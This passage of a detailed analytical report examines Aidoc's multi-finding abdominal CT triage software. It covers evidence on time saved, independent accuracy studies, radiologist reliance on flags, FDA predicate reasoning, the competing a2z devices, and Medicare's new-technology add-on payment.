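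This comparison is weaker than a before-and-after study because flagged and unflagged patients differ. A patient with a bleed is more likely to look ill, and a technician who notices blood on the screen may phone the radiologist. The outpatient result also depends on only 39 flagged scans. Still, the outpatient difference is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

Aidoc sells the 14-finding package mainly as a remedy for crowded emergency departments, but emergency patients gained the least in these data. An emergency department where the typical scan waits 80 minutes could benefit more, so a hospital should check its own waiting times before it expects a benefit. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) reports that the time from scan to interpretation rose by 27% between 2023 and 2024 in an analysis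 of 2.9 million US outpatient scans paid for by Medicare.

The third reason is how radiologists receive the flag. The newest systematic review, by Momin and colleagues, covers 38 studies of software that triages the worklist. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the review's main result as a 43.7% cut in turnaround time with software that reordered the worklist, compared with 7.6% with software that only sent a notification.

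The multi-triage device belongs in the second group because its flags appear in a separate application. In the earlier example, a scan waits 40 minutes and takes ten minutes to read, so cutting turnaround time by 43.7% would save about 22 minutes, and cutting it by 7.6% would save about four. The queueing model predicted a saving of 30 minutes for flagged scans because it assumes that the radiologist always opens them next. Radiologists will not always do that if they are concentrating on another scan or have stopped looking at the notification window.

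The two percentages come from different hospitals, so longer queues at the one where software reordered the list may explain part of the gap. But *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes an older study that supports the same conclusion. In that study, software moved head scans up the queue without the radiologists' knowledge, and the median time to a report for non-urgent scans that it judged abnormal fell from 512 minutes to 19. The radiologists didn't have to notice a notification or decide to trust it. A hospital that connects the multi-triage device's flags to its own worklist software might therefore save more time than one that relies on the desktop application.

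### Length of stay

A faster report helps a patient only if treatment also starts sooner or goes better. Few studies measure whether this happens, and most of those use length of stay as their measure.

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, a review, cites a study by Davis and colleagues of a hospital that introduced prioritisation software. Average report turnaround time fell from 67 to 59 minutes, and length of stay fell from 471 to 425 minutes. Something else in the hospital had probably also improved, because patients left 46 minutes sooner while their reports arrived only eight minutes sooner. However, a report that arrives a few minutes earlier can sometimes shorten a stay by much more, for example if it reaches a surgeon before a shift ends.

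In *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE*, Petry, Lansky and colleagues (2022) compared inpatients with a brain bleed or a pulmonary embolism before and after Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles introduced triage software, and found shorter stays afterwards. To test whether the hospital had simply become quicker at discharging people, they also followed three groups that the software should not have helped: other patients who had the same kinds of scan, patients with hip fractures, and the hospital's patients as a whole. If discharge had become quicker in general, those groups should have gone home sooner too.

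The control groups make the result more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, but they cannot rule out a change that affected only patients with bleeds or clots, such as a new treatment protocol. A shorter stay is also ambiguous, because it can mean that patients recovered faster or that more of them died early.

Most of this evidence comes from single-hospital studies. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, a 2024 review of many kinds of imaging AI, included 48 studies, and 30 of them were each done at a single institution.

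### Independent tests of Aidoc's abdominal tools

Aidoc worked on abdominal scans long before CARE. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Detection Software for Acute Findings*, which Aidoc summarises on its website, tested an early algorithm that looked for three warning signs: free gas, free fluid, and fat stranding (a haziness in the fat around an inflamed organ). The researchers collected 100 consecutive scans with at least one of the signs and 100 without any. The algorithm caught 91 of 98 positive scans and wrongly flagged three of 96 negative ones, which gives a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 97%. (The results cover 194 scans, and the summary does not explain what happened to the other six.)

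Those three signs accompany many conditions. Fat stranding can surround an inflamed appendix, diverticulum or pancreas, so a single detector covered a wide range of emergencies but did not identify which one was present. The multi-triage device gives the radiologist a more specific suspicion, but it does not cover pancreatitis, which a fat-stranding detector might have flagged.

The best independent test of an Aidoc product on abdominal scans is the Emory study, which included routine contrast scans of the abdomen as well as the chest. Mansuri and colleagues found that the flag for unexpected embolism detected 336 of 457 clots. Its specificity was 99.8%, which implies roughly 70 false flags on nearly 37,000 scans without a clot, so about four in five of its flags were correct. Of the flags for suspected embolism, 92.3% were correct.

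Those rates are much better than expected from the accuracy figures in Aidoc's FDA submissions. At the 90.1% specificity reported there for the unexpected-embolism flag, the software would have raised about 3,600 false flags on the same scans, and only about one flag in ten would have been correct. Unless Emory used a much stricter threshold than Aidoc did, the negative scans in the FDA test must have been unusually hard.

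The researchers also checked some results against dedicated embolism scans, which show clots better than routine scans, done within the next 30 days. In 61 patients, the second scan confirmed a clot that the radiologist had reported as definite or possible on the first. The software had flagged 42 of the 61 (69%), similar to its sensitivity in the whole study. But these patients are not typical, because their doctors had a reason to order another scan.

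Other hospitals have obtained very different results with the same tools. Mansuri and colleagues cite sensitivities from 63.0% to 96.8% for the suspected-embolism flag and from 50.0% to 96.4% for the unexpected-embolism flag, so one hospital's figures don't reliably predict another's. A hospital that buys the multi-triage device would need to audit it on its own scans, ideally for each of the 11 findings. Collecting enough cases of the rare findings would take a long time. For example, a hospital that sees one spleen injury a month would need four years to collect 48 cases. Even if the software caught 46 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

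### How radiologists respond to flags

The case for the FDA's lighter requirements depends on radiologists reading unflagged scans as carefully as before. They could become more careful with flagged scans, because they know what to look for.

AI helps radiologists detect some findings. Mansuri and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists detected 80.0% of unexpected embolisms without AI and 96.2% with it. Radiologists often miss these clots because they stop searching once they have found what the scan was for. The same error can happen with abdominal scans, for example when a radiologist finds a kidney stone and overlooks early appendicitis. Mansuri and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which AI helped weaker radiologists more than strong ones.

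There is little to gain for other findings. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* tested Aidoc's brain-bleed software on 2,916 past head scans from a busy Australian trauma centre and found two small bleeds that the original reports had missed, or about one in 1,400 scans. At that rate, 20,000 head scans a year would include 13 or 14 missed bleeds.

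The Singapore study contains the most direct evidence on how radiologists treat scans that software rates as normal. The median time from opening such an X-ray to finishing the report fell by 90%, from two minutes to 12 seconds. For critical X-rays, it fell by 36%. Much of the saving must be typing, because a template can easily generate a normal report. But the 12 seconds include the time spent looking at the image, and it is hard to believe that the radiologists looked as long as before. Sridharan and colleagues did not measure whether they missed more abnormalities. The radiologists also knew that the software had rated these X-rays as normal, whereas the multi-triage device does not label any scan as normal. A radiologist who knows that the device has checked a scan for 11 conditions may still take the lack of an alert to mean that the scan is normal.

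The benefit could disappear if radiologists read unflagged scans slightly less carefully. Suppose, for illustration and ignoring false flags, that 100 scans in 1,000 show one of the 11 findings and the software flags 97 of them. Another 100 scans show something important that is not on the list, such as pancreatitis or a tumour. Without the software, radiologists overlook 4% of both kinds. If a flag cuts that to 1%, they overlook about three fewer findings on the 97 flagged scans. But if they overlook 7% instead of 4% on the remaining 103, they overlook about three more there, which cancels the gain. Only three of those 103 scans are the software's own misses, so the greater danger in this example is that radiologists become less attentive to conditions the software isn't designed to detect.

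The opposite error is to believe a wrong flag. The radiologists in Singapore checked the software's suggestions and removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of X-rays. They added a finding the software had not suggested in only 3.1%. This could mean that the software found nearly everything and suggested too much, or that the radiologists checked its suggestions more carefully than they searched for other findings. The study had no independent set of correct answers to show which explanation was right.

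To measure over-reliance properly, researchers would have to deliberately include wrong and missing flags and compare readings of the same scans with and without them. The design of *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* would be easy to adapt. Two readers each read 1,795 brain scans twice, once with the software's ranking and once without it, at least two weeks apart. They read the scans in blocks of about 23, roughly the workload of one sitting. The same test with abdominal scans could include some cases of pancreatitis, to see whether readers overlook it more often when the software hasn't flagged it.

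*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, classifies 20 of them as studies of screening or triage. These focused more on workflow, time and efficiency than the studies of diagnosis did.

False alerts can reduce radiologists' trust even if each one takes little time. At the Australian trauma centre, 82% of the software's flags were correct. Most of the false ones came from calcium deposits or normal structures that look as dense as blood. The researchers still saw a risk of alert fatigue, because the false flags accumulated on the radiologists' dashboard. The earlier estimates suggest that the multi-triage device's flags could be correct less often. If radiologists learn to ignore the flags, the software won't save time, and they could also ignore the rare flag for a dying bowel.

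Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, thinks detection and triage software can slow radiologists down even without fatigue. He says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that this happens because they have to track down every detection and decide which ones are real. Batra's team found no significant slowing, but they studied a flag for one condition, whereas the multi-triage device can raise several flags on one scan, each of which the radiologist has to confirm or dismiss.

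### Adverse-event reports and recalls

US device makers must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that one of their products may have contributed to, and any malfunction that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and individual radiologists report voluntarily. If a product is found to be defective, the maker can recall it, which for software usually means issuing a correction.

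These systems work best for visible breakdowns, such as a flag attached to the wrong patient or a server that stops sending notifications, and are a poor way to count missed findings. At Emory, Aidoc's two embolism tools missed about 550 clots in two years. The study used radiologists' reports as the correct answers, so radiologists had found every one of those clots. Some of the patients may have waited longer than they would have with a flag, but there was no wrong diagnosis to investigate, and radiologists have little reason to report software for failing to flag something they then found themselves.

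If both the software and the radiologist miss a finding, the error may go unnoticed for days. When the patient returns with a burst appendix and someone reviews the old scan, the hospital treats the case as a radiologist's error. Someone would have to check whether the software should have flagged the scan to connect the case to it. Delays to other patients are even harder to detect. If a patient with pancreatitis waited an extra eight minutes because flagged scans were read first, the delay would not appear in any database of adverse events.

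Reports also don't show how many scans a product has analysed, so ten reports could come from a thousand scans or a million. A product with conscientious users may collect more reports than a worse product with less careful users. Missed cases don't necessarily justify a recall either, because software that misses 3% of cases is not defective if its labelling states that rate. A lack of reports and recalls would therefore be weak evidence that triage software is safe, especially in its first year on the market.

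Active monitoring can find problems that nobody reports. Yi and colleagues describe ReclAIm, a research system that repeatedly tests medical image classifiers and compares the results with earlier ones. It detected a decline in 8 of 18 models, with accuracy down by as much as 40.6%. Mansuri and colleagues want to require standardised surveillance of medical AI after clearance, with results broken down by subgroup. At Emory, for example, the suspected-embolism flag caught 86.3% of clots in emergency patients aged 40 to 65 but 77.1% in outpatients of the same age, a difference that an overall figure would not show.

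### From one finding to 11

The evidence on queues should apply best to the multi-triage device, because a flagged scan skips the same queue whether it shows a clot or an abscess. The device should therefore also save the most time where waits are long and radiologists are scarce. Reordering the worklist should still work better than sending a notification, and its advantage may grow with the number of notifications.

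Studies of the older tools cannot show how the multi-triage device affects unflagged patients, because those tools flagged too few scans for anyone to notice an effect. Based on Thompson and colleagues' figures, Aidoc's embolism software flagged about one scan in 200 on the Chicago worklist. If each flagged patient's wait fell by 22 minutes, the other patients would each have waited less than ten seconds longer. In the earlier example of a mixed worklist, the multi-triage device flags one scan in 20, ten times as many, and the share would be higher in a department that reads mostly abdominal scans. A study of the device would therefore have to record the waits of unflagged patients, which most single-finding studies could safely leave out.

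The software's accuracy in hospital use is the least certain part of the evidence. If each of the 11 findings changed as Aidoc's embolism tools did at Emory, specificity for each would rise to between 99.1% and 99.8%. Assuming independent errors, between 2% and 10% of clean scans would get a false flag, compared with 24% on the FDA figures. But sensitivity would fall to between 74% and 87%, and the software would miss four to nine times as many cases as it did in Aidoc's test. Hospitals might then welcome the few false alarms without realising how many cases the software was missing. CARE may lose less accuracy in hospital use than the older algorithms did, and the 11 findings may not all shift in the same direction.

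How much faster reading helps also depends on the condition. For a stroke or a large embolism, doctors can often start treatment soon after they get the report. A patient with appendicitis may wait hours for an operating theatre, so a report that comes 20 minutes earlier may not bring the operation forward. Faster reading is most likely to save lives in intestinal ischemia, but the condition is rare. If 0.5% of scans show it, a hospital that performs 10,000 abdominal scans a year would see about 50 cases. Even if earlier reading cut deaths from 50% to 40%, figures chosen only for illustration, researchers would need nearly 800 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That hospital would take about 16 years to see so many cases, so the study would have to include many hospitals.

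## Related devices in the FDA's record

The FDA cleared 34 submissions from Aidoc between 2018 and 2026, according to *K253265 BriefCase-Triage*, an entry in the online clearance database 510k Database. Several of the products share the trade name BriefCase-Triage, so looking one up requires its submission number.

### From rib fractures to 11 findings

Aidoc had promised that the first product from its CARE1 foundation model would be a retrained version of its software for flagging rib fractures. The FDA cleared that version (K243548) on 11 December 2024. The decision took 26 days because Aidoc used a Special 510(k), a faster procedure for changes to a company's own device. Shryock (2025), in *Aidoc secures FDA clearance for AI-powered rib fracture detection*, credits models like CARE1 with cutting development time from years to weeks.

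The aortic dissection flag (K251406), which became the predicate for the multi-triage device, followed in May 2025. A new version of the flag for free gas in the abdomen (K253265) came in November. The table gives the results of Aidoc's standalone studies at the default setting. For devices with several findings, it shows the lowest and highest results.

| Aidoc device | Cleared | What it flags | Scans tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
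|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K243548 | 11 December 2024 | Three or more acute rib fractures | 308 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| K251406 (the predicate) | 30 May 2025 | Aortic dissection | 509 | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| K253265 | 6 November 2025 | Free gas in the abdomen | 394 | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| K252970 (the multi-triage device) | 7 January 2026 | 11 findings | 1,769 | 94.0–99.3% | 95.7–99.3% |
| K251195 | 27 January 2026 | Brain aneurysms of 3 mm or more | 544 | 87.8% | 91.6% |
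| K253578 | 26 February 2026 | Collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, broken or dislocated shoulder | 772 | 94.8–97.8% | 95.9–99.3% |

The brain aneurysm flag has the lowest figures, but it also covers smaller aneurysms, which are easier to miss. The version it replaced flagged only aneurysms above 5 mm (FDA, 2026).

Three of these results matter for the 14-finding package, because Aidoc's advertised averages of 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity leave out the three findings from its other tools. For large aortic aneurysm, the FDA summary gives a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 97.2%. If the package uses the versions in the table, the 14 findings average 96.6% sensitivity and 97.0% specificity. These averages are only slightly lower, but if errors are independent, about 35% of clean contrast scans would get at least one false flag, compared with 24% for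 the 11 findings alone.

The positive predictive values (PPVs) in these summaries are harder to compare. The FDA's *510(k) Summary* (2024) for the rib fracture flag gives an unlabeled figure of 68.3%, which must be the PPV. The predicate's PPV was 24.7%. Most of the gap comes from the different prevalences Aidoc assumed, which work out to about 10% for rib fractures and 2.5% for dissection. At 2.5% prevalence, the rib fracture flag would have a PPV of about 33%.

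The date of the last clearance in the table is uncertain. RegDataLab and 510k Database's *K253578 BriefCase-Triage* both give 26 February 2026, 101 days after the FDA received the submission, but the FDA's posted letter is dated 26 March. February is more likely, since the two dates differ only in the month and Aidoc had finished its summary by 12 February. The posted document also has at least one other typo, with the submission number printed as K253878 instead of K253578 in the summary's page headers.

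### Subgroup results for free gas

The public summary for the multi-triage device has no separate results for scans with and without contrast. Two months earlier, the FDA (2025) published a summary for the free gas flag in which Aidoc broke the results down by contrast, as well as by hospital, scanner, slice thickness, age and sex.

The software detected 113 of 120 cases on scans with injected contrast (94.2%) and 50 of 53 on scans without it (94.3%). This is reassuring for free gas, which looks black on any CT scan, but it is little evidence of how well software would detect a torn spleen, which can be nearly invisible without contrast.

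Sensitivity was 96.0% in patients aged 70 or under and 89.6% in older patients. The difference comes from only ten misses, so it could be due to chance. A breakdown by age would also be useful for intestinal ischemia and large bowel obstruction, which mostly affect older people. At the six hospitals, sensitivity for free gas ranged from 89.3% to 100%, but each hospital contributed only 26 to 32 positive scans.

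### How a one-finding device became the predicate for 11

A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Aidoc met the first requirement by describing the intended use broadly, as flagging suspected findings on CT so that specialists can prioritise scans. Under that description, dissection and appendicitis are different indications within the same intended use. In the summary the FDA published, Aidoc identifies one safety question for both devices, whether they triage findings accurately, and answers it with the standalone study. By this reasoning, the same question applies to each finding in a device that covers 11.

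Other companies have used predicates that differ more from their new devices. a2z Radiology AI, a Boston competitor, used head CT software as the predicate for its first abdominal device, according to Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025). Innolitics argues that devices for different body parts can still be equivalent if they raise the same safety questions and the maker tests for them. The firm sells help with FDA submissions, so it has an interest in a flexible rule, but the FDA did clear a2z's device.

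A company could in principle move far from its original product through a series of comparisons that each looked reasonable. The dissection flag's predicate was an older Aidoc dissection flag (K222329), which accepted only scans that included the chest. The 2025 version also accepted scans of the abdomen alone. The multi-triage device then added the pelvis, scans without contrast and 11 new findings.

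This objection is weaker for accuracy, because Aidoc tested each finding separately, on 280 scans, against fixed goals. A chain of comparisons is most dangerous when each product only has to be nearly as good as the last, because small losses can accumulate. Here the goals became stricter. The predicate had to reach 80% sensitivity and specificity, and the multi-triage device also had to exceed an AUC of 0.95 for every finding.

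The reply is weaker for the number of false flags per scan. The predicate wrongly flagged 7.2% of negative scans in its test. The multi-triage device could wrongly flag from 4% to 27% of clean scans, depending on how much its errors on different findings overlap. Testing findings one at a time cannot narrow that range. Aidoc's comparison table includes patient age, image format and the number of operating points, but not false flags per scan.

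Evidence of time saved also passes from one device to the next. In each of these summaries, Aidoc measures time to notification, compares it with the predicate's and concludes that clinicians may save as much time as before:

- The rib fracture flag took 41.4 seconds, and its predecessor took 70.1.
- The dissection flag took 10.7 seconds, compared with 38.0 for the older version.
- The free gas flag took 10.4 seconds, compared with 264.4.

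These are real improvements in processing speed. But none of the studies measured how soon a radiologist opened a flagged scan, so a comparison with the predicate adds no evidence about that delay. The timing data for the dissection flag are also inconsistent, because the FDA summary lists times for 212 correct flags, but the software flagged only 190 of the 205 test scans that showed a dissection.

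### A foundation model missing from the predicate's summary

In arguing for equivalence, Aidoc states that both devices come from a locked foundation model. The summary for the predicate, the 2025 dissection flag, does not mention a foundation model. Its comparison table describes both the 2025 device and the older version as an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images". Seven months later, Aidoc described the 2025 device as an algorithm fine-tuned from a foundation model.

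The later description is probably right. In the 2025 summary, Aidoc reported changes to how it trained the algorithm. It also cited the new rib fracture flag as a reference device, which supports a technical point without serving as the predicate. That citation makes sense if the two products shared CARE. Aidoc may have reused the old wording in the table, and the FDA may have received a fuller description than it published.

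The rib fracture summary does not mention a foundation model either, even though Aidoc promoted the product as the first one built on CARE1. A count of foundation-model devices based on searching FDA summaries for the term would therefore miss both products. It might also miss the free gas flag, which Aidoc may have rebuilt on CARE too, since Aidoc cited the dissection flag as a reference device for it and the two are almost equally fast.

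The shared model was probably not essential to the clearance, because a2z obtained a clearance using a predicate device made by another company for a different part of the body.

### Plans for future changes

A company can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new 510(k) submission.

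The FDA record for the multi-triage device shows no authorised plan, and neither the rib fracture flag nor the four-finding device has one. The 510k Database lists one for the free gas flag, although the FDA's letter and the summary do not mention a plan.

Most AI devices lack such a plan. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised that quarter, 12 of which referenced one.

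Aidoc might find that its device misses organ injuries on scans without contrast and retrain it on more of those scans. With a plan that covered retraining, Aidoc could release the new version once it had passed the agreed tests. Without one, Aidoc has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, submit a new 510(k). Hospitals might wait longer for the improvement, but the FDA would see the new results before release. That extra check has some value for software with 11 findings, because retraining for one finding can make the software worse at detecting another.

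A plan would probably not have let Aidoc add findings. a2z's plan covers more training data, changes to how the software combines models and prepares images, and a wider range of slice thicknesses. Innolitics notes that the plan does not include new indications, which would change what the device is for.

### a2z Radiology AI's devices

The FDA cleared a2z's first device, a2z-Unified-Triage, on 24 November 2025, according to 510k Database's *K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage*. It flags seven findings on scans of the abdomen and pelvis in adults aged 22 or over. Aidoc's package lacks three of them: acute pancreatitis, acute cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and hydronephrosis (a kidney swollen with urine). Aidoc flags only one cause of hydronephrosis, an obstructive stone.

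a2z tested all seven findings on the same 675 scans, which came from 643 patients at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and another decided when they disagreed. Innolitics reports the following results, mostly for the setting that balances sensitivity and specificity.

| Finding | Positive scans (of 675) | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cholecystitis | 77 | 0.985 | 92.2% | 95.8% |
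| Acute pancreatitis | 99 | 0.994 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Unruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm | 76 | 0.995 | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Acute diverticulitis | 76 | 0.995 | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Hydronephrosis (high-sensitivity setting) | 97 | 0.976 | 89.7% | 92.9% |
| Free air | 112 | – | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 99 | – | 88.9% | 98.1% |

The table has no AUC for free air or small bowel obstruction because a2z had to show only sensitivity and specificity above 80% for those two. For the other five, the goal was an AUC above 0.95. Aidoc applied the AUC goal to small bowel obstruction as well and narrowly met it.

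The two companies tested different scans, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them. For diverticulitis, each device missed two cases, but Aidoc's sensitivity was 98.6% and a2z's was 97.4% because a2z had only about half as many positive scans.

The difference is larger for small bowel obstruction. At the balanced setting, a2z's device missed 11 of 99 cases, and Aidoc's missed seven of 154, but a2z's specificity was higher, at 98.1% compared with 96.0%. At a2z's more sensitive setting, its sensitivity was 94.9% and its specificity 91.7%, which both look worse than Aidoc's. These results do not settle which software is better, because one test may have contained more early or partial obstructions. Hospitals have obtained very different sensitivities even with the same Aidoc flag. A fair comparison would run both products on the same scans.

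Aidoc's study had more positive scans for each finding, so its sensitivity figures are more precise. The a2z study had at least 563 negative scans for each finding, about four times as many as Aidoc's, so its specificity figures are more precise.

Using one set of scans for every finding also lets a2z count how many scans with none of the seven findings were falsely flagged. Innolitics does not report that count. The specificities in the table would imply false flags on about 29% of clean scans if the errors were independent and 11% if they overlapped completely. Free air accounts for the largest share of the false flags. A device that checks for fewer findings does not necessarily produce fewer false alarms.

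a2z has since obtained two more clearances. Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026) lists the ten findings of a2z-Abdo-Triage, which the company announced in September:

- appendicitis and abscess
- injuries to the spleen, liver and kidneys
- a stone blocking the ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder), and a swollen ureter
- bleeding behind the abdominal cavity, blood or complex fluid inside it, and a large volume of ordinary fluid

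a2z-Omni-Triage followed in November, with nine findings. Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026) lists a collapsed lung, two kinds of fluid around the lungs, bowel perforation, moderate or severe hydronephrosis, aortic aneurysms of at least 5 cm, two groups of pelvic fracture, and soft tissue abscess. According to the article, each device's findings had their own definitions and performance tests.

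Neither *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) nor *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) gives a study size or accuracy figures for the newer devices. Hospitals would need to look for these details in the FDA summaries before comparing products.

a2z counts 26 findings across its three devices, but some of them overlap. Hydronephrosis appears on two of the lists, once in any degree and once as moderate or severe. Aortic aneurysm also appears twice, and a perforated bowel is a common cause of free air. a2z counts pelvic fractures as two findings where Aidoc counts one.

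a2z's three devices cover nine of the multi-triage device's 11 findings, though not always with the same definition. The two they don't cover are intestinal ischemia and large bowel obstruction. a2z's devices also lack aortic dissection, which is in Aidoc's 14-finding package. A hospital would have a reason to prefer Aidoc if it worries most about intestinal ischemia, or a2z if it wants flags for pancreatitis.

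### Aidoc's claim to be first

The FDA cleared a2z's device, which checks abdominal CT scans for seven urgent conditions in one pass, six weeks before it cleared Aidoc's. Aidoc's product was therefore not the first cleared to flag several abdominal emergencies, though Aidoc calls it the first comprehensive foundation model AI for abdominal CT. a2z made a similar claim when its own device was cleared. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025) describes that device as "first-of-its-kind."

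The multi-triage device was not the first cleared product built on a foundation model either, since Aidoc's own software for flagging rib fractures was cleared 13 months earlier. It may not even be the first to combine a foundation model with several abdominal findings. According to Innolitics, the summary for a2z's device does not use the term "foundation model", but its description of training and testing suggests that the device uses one.

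Aidoc's device appears to be the first that the FDA cleared to flag ten or more findings on abdominal CT from one foundation model. That is an achievement, though narrower than the product's title suggests. "Comprehensive" also overstates its coverage, since a2z's smaller device already covered pancreatitis and an inflamed gallbladder.

Aidoc's Breakthrough designation entitled its multi-triage device to priority review, but the designation did not obviously save much time. The FDA took 112 days to decide on that device and 117 days to decide on a2z's seven-finding device.

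### The European CE mark and First Read

Aidoc also has a CE mark for 14 findings. The mark allows a company to sell a product in the European Union and is independent of FDA decisions. For most medical software of this kind, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the maker's evidence. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so outsiders often have less to examine than they do for a 510(k) clearance.

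The number of findings covered can differ greatly between the US and European systems. In November, a2z Radiology AI (2026) announced EU certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis and helps to draft reports. The company's three US triage devices cover 26 findings. The European product has a different function and covers more parts of the body, so the larger number does not mean that European regulators accepted the same device for more findings.

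Aidoc is also moving towards report drafting. In June 2026 the FDA gave a Breakthrough designation to First Read for analysing chest X-rays and drafting preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation is not a clearance. A tool that drafts a report goes beyond triage and notification, so Aidoc could not get it cleared by the route it used for the multi-triage device.

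## Medicare's decision to pay

Since 1 October 2026, a hospital that uses the multi-triage device on a Medicare inpatient has been able to receive up to $137.53 on top of its usual payment for the stay. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, approved the extra money in its yearly inpatient payment rule, released on 31 July (CMS, 2026). Aidoc had to pass a cost test, but it did not have to show that the software improves care.

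### A fixed sum for each stay

Medicare pays most hospitals one sum for an inpatient stay, however much the hospital spends on it. CMS sorts stays into groups by diagnosis and severity and gives each group a weight, which is higher for groups that usually cost more. In fiscal year 2027, a stay with a weight of 1 earns about $6,849 for operating costs before local adjustments, and a stay with a weight of 2 earns twice as much, according to the rates in the Healthcare Financial Management Association's summary of the rule, *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). A hospital that buys a new tool normally has to pay for it out of the same sum.

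CMS calculated the 2027 weights from claims for fiscal year 2025, which ended three months before the FDA cleared the multi-triage device, so the weights cannot include its cost. The new technology add-on payment is meant to fill this gap until the claims data include the cost, which takes two or three years. CMS does not cut other payments to fund the add-on. It expects to spend about $1.7 billion on add-ons in fiscal year 2027, and its *Final Payment Rules* page lists an increase of about $779 million over the previous year.

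For most technologies, including this one, the add-on is 65% of the smaller of two amounts:

$$\text{add-on} = 0.65 \times \min(\text{cost of the technology},\ \text{cost of the stay} - \text{usual payment})$$

If the stay costs less than the usual payment, the hospital gets no add-on. The maximum add-on of $137.53 is 65% of the device's average cost, so the average is about $212.

If the usual payment for a stay is $9,000 and the stay costs the hospital $8,900, Medicare pays no add-on. If the stay costs $9,100, the add-on is $65. The hospital gets the full $137.53 only if the stay costs at least $9,212, which still leaves about $74 of the software's average cost uncovered. The add-on does not depend on whether a flag was correct or whether a radiologist opened the scan sooner.

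CMS counts the device as new from 7 January 2026, the date of the FDA's decision. Under its current policy, add-on payments continue through the fiscal year in which the third anniversary of that date falls, so these could last until 30 September 2029. CMS resets the maximum payment each year.

### What CMS tested

An ordinary applicant must show that its technology is new, that the usual payment is too low for the cases in which hospitals use it, and that it is a substantial clinical improvement over what is already available. A device with Breakthrough designation could take an alternative route once the FDA had authorised it for the designated use. CMS then treated it as new and waived the clinical improvement requirement, so the applicant had to show only that the usual payment was too low.

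For the cost test, CMS compares the average charges for whole hospital stays involving the technology with a threshold for the relevant payment groups. Software that costs $212 can therefore pass if the patients it is used for are expensive to treat.

CMS estimates that hospitals' costs for CT are 3.2% of what they charge, the lowest ratio among the 19 types of service in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2026), an unsigned summary of the rule. At that ratio, $212 of software would correspond to about $6,600 in charges. If Aidoc converted its price this way, the charge for the software itself could have helped its cases exceed the threshold.

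CMS proposed the payment in April and adopted it unchanged. HFMA reports only one comment, from Aidoc, which vouched for the software's clinical impact, agreed with the cost per case and confirmed that the device was not substantially similar to existing tools.

A few months earlier, the FDA had accepted Aidoc's argument that the device was substantially equivalent to Aidoc's own flag for aortic dissection. A device can be substantially equivalent to another for the FDA without being substantially similar to it for CMS, which requires that the two work in much the same way, fall into the same payment groups and serve similar patients with a similar disease. A flag for appendicitis works like a flag for aortic dissection, but the patients have different diseases.

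Bayesian Health's AI software for warning hospitals of possible sepsis took the same route to an add-on payment and drew more criticism than Aidoc's. Most commenters were in favour, but some had concerns about its performance, and others argued that hospitals should treat such software as an ordinary running cost. CMS replied that the company did not have to prove the product was a substantial clinical improvement. CMS could have given the same reply to any doubts about whether Aidoc's flags help patients.

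CMS approved 16 applications through the alternative route for 2027. *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a notice from the American College of Cardiology, lists 11 such applications for heart and vascular products, of which seven were approved, three withdrawn and one denied. The denied product, the CARA System, had not received the necessary FDA authorisation by the 1 May deadline. CMS decided seven applications through the ordinary route, approving three, all for drugs or gene therapies, and rejecting four. For two of those four, it could not determine that the product was a substantial clinical improvement. The ordinary route was plainly harder, although the two groups of products are too different for a strict comparison.

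### What a substantial clinical improvement would require

CMS does not rely on the FDA's criteria when it judges clinical improvement, so clearance would not have settled the matter. An applicant can meet the standard in any of these ways:

- The technology offers a treatment to patients who do not respond to existing treatments or cannot have them.
- It diagnoses a condition that was previously undetectable, or diagnoses one earlier than existing methods can, and there is evidence that this changes how doctors manage the patient.
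- It significantly improves clinical outcomes. Fewer deaths or complications would count, as would fewer later procedures, fewer hospital admissions, a shorter stay or a better quality of life.
- The evidence as a whole shows a substantial improvement in some other way.

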